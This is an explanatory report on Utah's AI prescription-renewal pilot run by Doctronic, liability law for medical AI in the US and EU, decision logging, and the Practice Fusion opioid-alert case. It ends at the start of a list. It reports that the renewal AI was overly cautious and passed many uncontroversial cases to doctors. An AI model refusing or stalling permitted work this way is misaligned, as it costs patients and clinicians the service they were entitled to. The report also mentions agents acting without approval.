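The board did gain some influence. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office about proposed pilots. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to urge the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

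### Whether the AI needs the patient's records

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the state considered whether to make Doctronic obtain each patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these and write down the reason if the patient declined both. Option C would change nothing.

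The office recommended option B, partly because human prescribers often have little more information than the AI. Doctors in emergency departments prescribe without a full record, and staff in ordinary practices approve renewals from a queue with limited review. A Utah pharmacist can give a patient an emergency supply of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The office also feared that option A would exclude people who have no regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But these people could still have had the free video appointment, so option A would have excluded only those who refused it or couldn't manage it.

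The office conceded that its comparison with human prescribers is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. In addition, Doctronic's patients have long-term illnesses, for which old records are most useful.

The office's other main argument, made less convincingly, was that records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic points out that both require blood tests for safe use. The same memorandum proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, within 30 days of their first refill. For medicines like these, a record could reveal a problem that the patient's answers would not.

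The office did propose extra checks for the riskiest drugs. Before renewing apixaban, for example, Doctronic would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any of them. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. These rules would restore much of the human review that the pilot was meant to avoid, but only for the patients who most need it.

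### The results so far

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was about choosing treatments for new complaints, which is a different task from noticing that an old treatment has become unsafe. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors.

About three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the AI and rated the risk of each as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

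The state then released results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendation in most cases. The company has publicly reported a 97% agreement rate and no adverse events.

On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER published more detailed figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

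The completion rate was low, possibly because some patients gave up, failed the identity check, or asked for drugs that were not on the list. The AI also transferred many cases to doctors. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told the Associated Press that the system had been overly cautious and often transferred uncontroversial decisions. Caution makes the system safer, but each transfer takes up doctors' time, which the pilot was supposed to save.

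The figures also suggest that the pilot is far from full autonomy. If only requests that the AI completed count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines can have reached it, and the agreement's drug list has nine classes.

An error rate is hard to calculate from the 13 disputed renewals because the summary does not give the number that physicians reviewed. The 13 are 0.6% of all requests and more than 2% of those the AI completed. Objections from two doctors are much better evidence of a mistake than an objection from one. While doctors review every renewal before the pharmacy fills it, they can stop such mistakes. In phase 3, a sample of 5–10% would be expected to include about one of the 13.

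### What agreement with doctors measures

An agreement rate of 97% sounds reassuring, but it can hide the errors that matter most, because most renewals are safe. In this invented example, two programs each handle 1,000 requests. Thirty are unsafe to renew, and the reviewing doctors identify all of them:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 30 | 5 |
| Safe requests refused | 0 | 40 |
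| Agreement with doctors | 97.0% | 95.5% |

Program A approves every renewal and has the higher score. Program B stops 25 of the 30 dangerous renewals but scores lower because it also refuses some patients who could safely have had their medicine. Boyd's description suggests that Doctronic is more like program B. The agreement requires Doctronic to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, so the state should be able to tell whether disagreements are over approvals or refusals.

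Real reviewers will also miss some unsafe requests. Doctronic's own physicians do the reviews, and automation bias may incline them to approve whatever the AI has approved. A reviewer who sees only the information the AI collected will also make the errors caused by gaps in it. If the kidney test is missing, for example, both will wrongly approve the renewal.

The state has begun using ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's figures. They are more independent than Doctronic's employees, but they too can only find what is in the file. Researchers would learn more by following patients after the renewal and comparing how often Doctronic's patients and similar patients with ordinary renewals go to hospital for bleeding, falls or other effects of their medicines.

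A fair test also needs a human baseline. Nobody has published how often two independent doctors would object to a renewal that a busy practice approved. If the state mixed ordinary renewals with Doctronic's and didn't tell its volunteers which were which, they could measure both error rates. The thirteen disputed renewals would be less worrying if human prescribers had twice the error rate.

### Benefits that the state has yet to measure

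Running out of medicine is dangerous too. The AI office cites estimates that patients not taking their prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A $4 renewal may keep a patient who faces a long drive or a wait of several weeks from stopping her blood pressure pills.

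However, the pilot could prevent at most some of the 125,000 deaths, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals solve none of these. Many of Doctronic's users may also have a doctor who would have renewed the prescription in a day or two. For these users, an error rate may be unacceptable even if it is acceptable for someone who would otherwise go without treatment. In its three-month update, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

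Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, who warns that patients may miss the preventive care they would have received at a renewal appointment. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

### Who would answer for a wrong renewal

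When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient knows whom to blame. Jaiswal and co-authors describe a short line from a named clinician to her licence, her licensing board and her malpractice insurer. With Doctronic, the patient might have to look to the company that built the system, a physician it hired to check earlier requests, the pharmacy, the state or even herself, since she agreed to the terms of service. Each element of accountability changes:

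| | Ordinary renewal | Autonomous renewal by Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The doctor can explain her decision from the patient's record | The company has logs but no duty under the agreement to give patients a record |
| Sanctions | The state can discipline the doctor | The state can end the agreement |
| Redress | The doctor or her insurer pays | The company or its insurer pays, unless its terms prevent this |

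The AI office says that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, so there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But the signed agreement with Doctronic protects doctors from discipline just for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. The named doctor may never have seen the request and, unless a later amendment removed that protection, does not risk their licence for it.

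Doctronic's terms of service could also have left an injured patient with very little compensation. According to the AI office's May memorandum, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Six monthly renewals cost $24, so the cap would normally have been $200. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals.

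It is unclear how far Doctronic complied. Jaiswal and co-authors reported at the end of August that its terms still denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required patients to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator instead of a court. The AI office says in its published answers that companies in the sandbox may not "broadly" disclaim liability for medical harm. Both accounts could be accurate if Doctronic changed its terms after the commentary or if the rule still permits a cap on damages.

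Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, which the company describes as the first policy of its kind. The state requires every company in the sandbox to have such insurance or set aside its own money for claims. Insurance only makes payment more likely once a claim has succeeded. A liability insurer generally owes no more than the company does, so the $200 cap, if valid, would protect the insurer too. Mello says that courts have not settled who is responsible in such cases, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

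A claimant would also need evidence of what the system asked, what she answered and why it approved the renewal. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision point, but the company holds the logs, and its reports to the state leave out patients' identities. The logs could settle whether the system asked about bleeding. They may be less reliable about why it approved the renewal, since a language model's written reasons can leave out what led to its answer.

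### The FDA and the newer pilots

Utah can waive only its own rules. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Under the agreement, Doctronic must obtain any federal permission it needs. The AI office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over medical software.

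The FDA's restraint does not mean it has found the system safe, and a later administration could choose to intervene. Because the FDA held back, Utah officials and the experts they chose to consult decided whether the pilot could begin.

Utah has since approved four more companies:

| Company | What its AI may do |
|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medicines |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions |
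| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and recommend creams or other treatments for the skin |
| Expect Fitness | Assess patients and guide them through physical therapy exercises |

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. Outside evaluators will now review new proposals along with the state's own reviewers, which addresses one of the early criticisms of the Doctronic pilot.

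Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's in that its AI can recommend a medicine no doctor has previously prescribed for the patient. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. Acne creams are also a cautious choice, since a mistake is unlikely to cause lasting harm.

Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which approval of one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first intended. The timing gives her warning some support, because Utah approved first-time acne prescriptions while it was still checking Doctronic's figures on renewals. Doctronic's founders also hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics for low-risk cases. The company is in talks to expand into Arizona and Wyoming, where regulators would have little besides Utah's data to judge it by.

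## Who is liable when medical AI harms a patient

Doctronic's customers accept terms of service that may limit what they can claim, but most patients whose doctors use AI have no contract with the developer. If the AI harms them, they depend on ordinary liability law, which differs greatly between the United States and the European Union.

A 62-year-old man tells his doctor that he has been tired for weeks. A blood test shows anaemia from a lack of iron, which in a man his age can be a sign of bleeding from bowel cancer, so guidelines call for a colonoscopy. The hospital's decision support program reads his record, rates his cancer risk as low, and recommends iron tablets and another blood test in six months. It gives no reasons. The doctor follows the recommendation. Fourteen months later, a surgeon removes a tumour that has spread to the man's lymph nodes.

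Nobody knows why the program rated his risk as low. Several things may have gone wrong, and they point to different defendants:

| What may have gone wrong | Who was probably at fault | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The program underrates the risk of cancer in anaemic men | Developer | The program's results for many similar patients |
| The hospital set the threshold for a cancer warning too high | Hospital | A record of the settings and tests on local patients |
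| The blood test never reached the program | Hospital or the supplier of its record system | A log of what the program received |
| He mentioned blood in his stool and the doctor didn't write it down | Doctor | His testimony and her notes |

Or the program may have worked as designed. If it catches 95% of cancers, it misses the other 5%, and his may have been one of them.

### What he must prove against the doctor

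Malpractice law in the United States is mainly state law, but the basic requirements are similar across states. The patient must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, that this caused his injury, and that he suffered a loss. He usually needs another doctor to testify about the standard.

The program's opacity hardly hinders this claim, because an expert can testify that a competent doctor would have ordered a colonoscopy for this man whatever the program recommended. The jury doesn't need to know how the program works. Opacity may even weaken the doctor's defence, since she can't cite the program's reasons for departing from the guidelines.

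He must also show that the delay probably made a difference, and courts generally require a likelihood of more than 50%. Suppose 90 of every 100 such patients survive if doctors find the cancer at once, and 70 survive if they find it 14 months later. If he dies, his family can argue that 20 of the 30 deaths after a late diagnosis were avoidable, which makes it 67% likely that the delay killed him.

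The standard of care may change as AI improves. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that it could come to include the use of AI. If so, a doctor who ignored a good program could be negligent too. The AMA raised this possibility in a brief on state policy, asking what liability physicians might face for the "use or non-use" of AI tools.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

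Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers decide what to settle for by predicting what a jury would do. Two experiments give some idea of how juries would decide.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a physician on treatment. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, the physician either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every story. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

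A jury might treat the doctor in the hypothetical case more favorably than the formal rule suggests, because she accepted the AI's unusual advice. A judge would tell jurors to compare her with a competent doctor, and some may think that competent doctors take advice from good software.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

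| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist had no clear protection when the AI missed the same thing, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Overruling a correct warning left the radiologist much worse off. A doctor who fears being sued therefore has a reason to order a test whenever software raises an alarm, even if she is fairly sure it is false. That would protect some patients from her mistakes but subject others to needless procedures.

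Participants tended to be more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. Jurors can evidently use an error rate without knowing how a system reaches its answers. However, these participants did not hear from expert witnesses or argue with one another, as real jurors would.

### Suing the hospital and the developer

A US hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, though many hospital doctors are independent contractors. The patient could also claim that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the program. Much of the evidence for this would be in the hospital's files. But if the hospital never tested the program on its own patients, those files will contain no bad test results, and the hospital can point out that many others don't test their programs either. A court would also find it much harder to penalise the hospital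 for never creating records than for destroying them.

The developer is the hardest party for a patient to hold liable. The patient can argue that the developer was careless, or use product liability, which in many states makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The patient faces four obstacles.

**Whether software is a product.** In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey judges used to assess defendants was not a product under the state's liability law. Other courts have been more willing to let such claims proceed. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, proceed over a teenager's suicide. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies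 are responsible for what their AI systems do (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

To prove that a product's design was defective, a patient in many states must describe a reasonable alternative. An engineer can point to the missing guard on a circular saw, but a model with billions of adjustable numbers has no equivalent part. An expert could train an interpretable model on the same data and show that it would have flagged this man. The comparison that Rudin wants developers to publish would then become evidence in court. But the expert would need the developer's data, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages may decide the case costs too much to bring.

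**Whether the program changed the decision.** The doctor might have prescribed iron tablets anyway. In the simulated consultations in Spain, 55.8% of doctors who saw a wrong suggestion made the same mistake, as did 38.8% of those who didn't see it. If those rates are right, and seeing the suggestion never prevented the mistake, about 70% of the doctors who repeated the error (38.8 ÷ 55.8) would have made it without the suggestion. A patient could not use these figures alone to show that the software was probably to blame. He would need evidence specific to his case, such as the doctor's testimony that she had meant to order a colonoscopy until she saw the recommendation.

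Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Any developer can include such a clause, even if the doctors using its software follow it nearly every time.

American courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence without knowing exactly what went wrong, for instance when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. This is unlikely to help a patient whose cancer an AI missed, because cancers can be missed even when everyone is careful.

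An AI system's opacity protects its developer much more than it protects the doctor. The patient would probably sue the doctor first, because that case requires only the patient's chart and an expert witness.

### A US exemption for software that doctors can check

The program's developer may never have had to show it to a regulator. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which puts it outside the FDA's control. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

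- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is the closest US law comes to requiring medical AI to explain itself. Developers don't have to meet it, but those who do can avoid the cost of FDA review.

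In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Its guidance treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a particular disease, or one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA relaxed this guidance in January 2026, when it said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

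The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, its general method, the data it learned from and how well it performed in testing, so that clinicians can review the basis for its output. A developer can provide all of this for an opaque model. The doctor in the invented case might read that the program is a neural network, trained on two million records and tested at five hospitals, and still not know why it rated this patient's risk as low.

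This information is useful, and London and others who rank testing above explanation would consider it the right kind. It helps the doctor decide how far to trust the program in general, and she can compare the program's advice with the guidelines. But she can't check the program's reasons for its advice about this patient, so the information is a strange way to satisfy a rule about the basis for a recommendation.

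The developer decides for itself whether its software is exempt. It could say that iron tablets were the only appropriate option for a patient rated low-risk, and unless the FDA later investigated, nobody would point out that the rating was wrong. The developer's statement that doctors can review every recommendation might help keep the software exempt and later support its argument in court that the doctor should have caught the error. The experiments with heat maps and flawed chatbot advice suggest that doctors often miss such errors even when the software gives a reason.

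Whether a patient can sue over a medical device depends partly on how the FDA reviewed it. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal law blocks most state claims over the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which generally leave patients free to sue.

The rules may change again. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's risk.

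### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the EU, the same program would almost certainly be a medical device, because European law puts software that informs diagnosis in that category and requires an outside body to assess it. That would also make it a high-risk system under the AI Act. According to *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025), developers of such systems must manage foreseeable risks, use representative data, keep technical documentation and event logs, give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and maintain accuracy and security.

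Under the transparency duty, a developer must make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain an output. The words "where applicable" weaken the duty, because a developer whose model has no such features can argue that this last requirement doesn't apply.

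The hospital bears part of the oversight duty. It must assign trained, competent people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and overrule the system. The doctor in the invented case could have overruled the program at any time. The Act gives hospitals a reason to train doctors like her better, but training may not be enough, since flawed advice from ChatGPT misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI.

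The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision involving an AI system seriously affects them. They can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the decision's main elements. But this right covers only a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare but not ordinary diagnostic devices. The man with the missed cancer therefore could not demand an explanation, although a patient whom an AI system put at the back of the queue in an emergency department could.

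Data protection law might entitle a harmed patient to an explanation. When a phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough. The right applies to solely automated decisions, but the same court had held in 2023 that a credit score counts as one if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could argue that a medical risk score also counts if a doctor always follows it. Both rulings were about credit, so a court might not extend them to medicine.

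The AI Act's duties for medical devices were due to begin in August 2027, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them until 2 August 2028. The Act provides no compensation, so an injured patient has to seek it under liability law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software is a product, which settles for the EU a question that American courts are still debating. Liability is strict, so patients don't have to prove that the developer was careless. They still have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect harmed them.

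The Directive makes this easier for him in several steps:

1. He presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. It does the same if he shows that the program broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned.
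3. If he has the evidence but technical complexity still makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes whatever is missing, as long as he shows that it is likely.
4. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. A patient doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. Opacity therefore hurts the developer, who has to produce evidence that the system was sound. This gives developers a reason to keep good records of their tests, and perhaps to build systems they can understand.

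The presumptions don't guarantee that the patient wins. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a program that never misses a cancer. If this program catches 95% of cancers, as its developer promised, and does equally well for anaemic men in their sixties, the developer has a strong defence. To show that a defect is likely, the patient needs evidence from the program's results for many patients that it does worse than it should for people like him.

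The best evidence may also no longer exist. Under the AI Act, hospitals and developers must keep a system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months, so a developer that deleted its logs after six months might have complied. His surgeon found the tumour after 14 months. The Directive gives him three years to sue from when he learns of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but no later than ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

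A program already on the market before 9 December stays under the old rules unless an update changes it substantially. A program that breaches safety rules is presumed defective, but until August 2028 a patient would have to rely mainly on the medical device rules to show a breach, because the AI Act's duties won't yet apply. However, the developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, so a cap like the $200 in Doctronic's terms would be void.

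The Directive doesn't cover doctors' mistakes. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with similar presumptions for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. In some countries, the developer may now be easier to hold liable than the doctor or hospital, which is the opposite of the situation in the United States.

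### Making the party best able to prevent harm pay

Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the AMA published its own proposal on 29 October 2026. Vaidya reports the AMA's complaint that people expect physicians to protect patients from harm by AI even though physicians don't control much of a tool's development and deployment. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, summarises the proposal's underlying principle that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent or reduce the harm.

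Economists and lawyers since Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) have defended versions of the idea that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should pay for it. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm. The developer can most cheaply prevent accidents caused by a fault in the program's training, because a doctor can't retrain a model. The hospital can most cheaply prevent those caused by a bad threshold, and the doctor those caused by an unrecorded symptom.

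But nobody can apply the principle to the man's case without knowing which of these happened. The developer will suspect the threshold, while the hospital will suspect the model. The AMA's rule settles who should pay only after logs and tests have established the cause.

In November the AMA went further, Bettelheim reports, calling for new laws to shield doctors who use an AI tool "as intended" if it harms a patient. Claims would instead go to manufacturers, vendors, and any hospital or insurer that required its doctors to use the tool. AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. The AMA gives the example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to check.

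A doctor's protection depends largely on what "as intended" means. Instructions generally tell doctors to use their own judgement, so a developer can argue that a doctor who simply followed the program was misusing it. If that argument succeeded, she would lose her protection in the cases for which the AMA designed it. If the phrase instead covers any doctor who does as the program recommends, she would have less reason to catch its mistakes, such as failing to recommend a colonoscopy for a 62-year-old man with anaemia who needs one.

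The AMA is also an interested party, since it represents physicians, whom patients usually sue. In 2025, at least one speaker on its own panel, Curtis, took a stricter view. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes Curtis as saying that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", though Curtis also wanted developers to be required to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

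Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Newsweek that health systems and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. In most states, he said, the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong. Hospitals are especially worried about agents that act without a clinician's approval, or that leave protected systems and expose patients' records. Bettelheim adds that hospitals want developers to monitor performance, because many systems are opaque and a hospital can't easily find their flaws.

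Hospitals are partly right that the developer is better placed to monitor the program, because it can compare results from hundreds of hospitals, while each hospital sees only its own. But only the hospital knows its own thresholds and which of its patients later turned out to have cancer, so the developer can't monitor the program without the hospital's help.

Contracts can change who pays after a court assigns liability. An indemnification clause is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay 70% of a $1 million award and the hospital to pay the rest. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full $1 million, and the developer has no more reason to fix the program than before the ruling. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework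 targets such clauses. This may be the framework's most useful part, because it would help under almost any theory of who should be liable.

### A duty to tell patients that AI was involved

The man in the invented case didn't know that a program had rated his risk. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that American law should require doctors to tell patients when AI is used this way. Rodriguez starts from *Canterbury v. Spence*, in which a federal appeals court held in 1972 that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider important to a decision about treatment. Courts have already applied similar reasoning to who provides the care, for example when another surgeon takes over an operation or a hospital sends scans elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez thinks it should also apply to AI judgement.

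The proposed rule would apply when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or a choice of treatment, but not when it is only a background tool. The doctor would not have to explain how the system works, so even a doctor using a completely opaque system could comply. The patient would gain no right to refuse the system or to demand a human alternative.

Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review its output and tell their patients that they use it. California has a narrower rule, which covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI writes and no licensed professional reads before they are sent.

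If the man had known that a program had recommended the tablets, he could have asked the doctor whether she agreed, and she might have reconsidered before he was harmed. Arguing in court that he should have been told would help him much less. To win damages for a failure to disclose, a patient generally has to show that a reasonable person who knew the truth would have chosen differently. Many reasonable people would have accepted the tablets anyway, especially if the doctor had added that the program was usually right.

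The hardest part of requiring notices is deciding when AI has played a meaningful role in a patient's care. A narrow rule would miss software that changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans, but a broad one would produce a notice at nearly every appointment, since 81% of the doctors in the AMA's survey already use AI in their work. Patients would soon stop reading the notices. They would be less likely to ignore one that included the program's recommendation and whether the doctor agreed with it.

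### Records that let an investigator rerun a decision

Most of the evidence in the table of possible faults consists of records. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* argues that explainability is one tool for accountability but can't provide it alone, and mentions data loggers that work like aircraft flight recorders. A recent system shows more clearly what a medical flight recorder could do.

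*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system that diagnoses emergency patients without writing any reasoning. At each step, a model gives a probability for every option, such as each possible disease or test. A separate controller then follows fixed rules, such as ordering a test if its probability reaches 0.5. The system logs the question, the information it had at the time, all the probabilities and the rule the controller applied.

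An investigator can return to any step, remove or replace a result, and run the case again. One patient with abdominal pain had a blood clot in the lung. The logged probability of a clot was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. Bao and colleagues traced each of the system's four confident mistakes to a single imaging report.

A log like this would considerably narrow the possible causes of the error in the invented case. If it contained no blood test, the fault would lie in the hospital's data feed. If it contained the blood test and the program had estimated the probability that the patient needed a colonoscopy at 0.48, just under the 0.5 threshold, the dispute would be over who chose that threshold. If the estimate was 0.03, the model itself would be the most likely cause, and the developer could be required to run it on a thousand similar men.

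The log can show that one report changed the diagnosis, but not why the model gave that report so much weight. Rerunning the case requires the same version of the software, which the developer has to keep. A log of the program's steps also doesn't record what the doctor saw on her screen or whether she read it.

Decision2Care, which can be audited, was somewhat less accurate than the best agents that reason in text. On 546 past emergency admissions, it was right 86.5% of the time, while such agents overall ranged from 86.1% to 91.7%. More than half of its shortfall against the two best agents came from one disease, inflammation of the gallbladder. It took about two seconds per case instead of more than 90, so rerunning a case many times is practical. Bao and colleagues tested it only on old records, so nobody yet knows how well such logs would hold up in a dispute over a real patient.

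### Whether liability law needs explanations

The patient can win a case against the doctor without any explanation of the program. Test results can show that the program was defective, logs can show what information it received, and rerunning it can show which facts mattered. The program's own explanation would be weaker evidence, because language models often leave out what led to their answers. Good records can therefore serve most of the purposes people hope explanations will serve in compensation claims.

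Strict liability could go further and remove the need to prove a defect, so a developer would pay for every cancer that its program missed. But this could penalise the safer option. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with cancer, a program misses 50 cases and doctors working alone would miss 150. Compensation is $400,000 for each missed case, but doctors pay only when they are negligent, say in 30 of the 150 cases. The developer would then pay $20 million and the doctors $12 million, even though the program missed 100 fewer cancers.

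| | Cancers missed | Cases that lead to payment | Total cost | Cost per patient assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, strict liability | 50 | 50 | $20 million | $200 |
| Doctors, liable for negligence | 150 | 30 | $12 million | $120 |

The program misses a third as many cancers as the doctors do but costs more in compensation, so a hospital that looked only at its budget would choose the doctors. The program would no longer cost more if patients received compensation on the same terms whether a doctor or the program made the mistake. New Zealand has a roughly similar public scheme, which pays for many treatment injuries without proof of fault, though it wouldn't cover every missed diagnosis.

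Insurers could reward careful developers by charging less to cover systems with good test results. But a company that can predict its payouts may treat them as a running cost. If retraining a system would cost $30 million and the lawsuits would cost $20 million, the company has no financial reason to retrain it. A regulator with access to the claims and the system's logs could order a correction anyway.

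None of this gives the man a reason for what happened to him. With good records, the hospital could tell him that the program had his blood test, rated his risk at 3%, and is wrong about one in 20 patients like him. That is more than many patients learn after a human doctor's mistake. The hospital could do this without an interpretable model, but someone would have to keep the logs and the old version of the software for as long as he is allowed to sue.

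## Practice Fusion: prescribing alerts paid for by an opioid maker

The faults in the missed-cancer example were all accidents, but a program's owner can also skew its advice on purpose, without having to break in as an outsider would. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, did this with the patient records software it supplied to tens of thousands of doctors' offices. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, paid the company nearly $1 million to build an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids.

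These drugs act for many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than short-acting opioids. Their labels reserve them for pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock, long-term treatment when other treatments are inadequate.

The alert was clinical decision support that used a few written rules rather than a learned model. Anyone with access to the rules could read them.

### What Purdue paid for

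Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free and earned money from advertising and from drug companies that sponsored alerts. It admitted the main facts of the case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which calls the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". Purdue's role became official when it pleaded guilty that November, according to the department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

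Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013. They considered a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped it in favour of one that would increase sales. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses of Purdue's leading opioid, and Practice Fusion offered to counteract this. An employee forecast that an alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. Under a contract that took effect on 1 March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records.

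The finished product had three parts:

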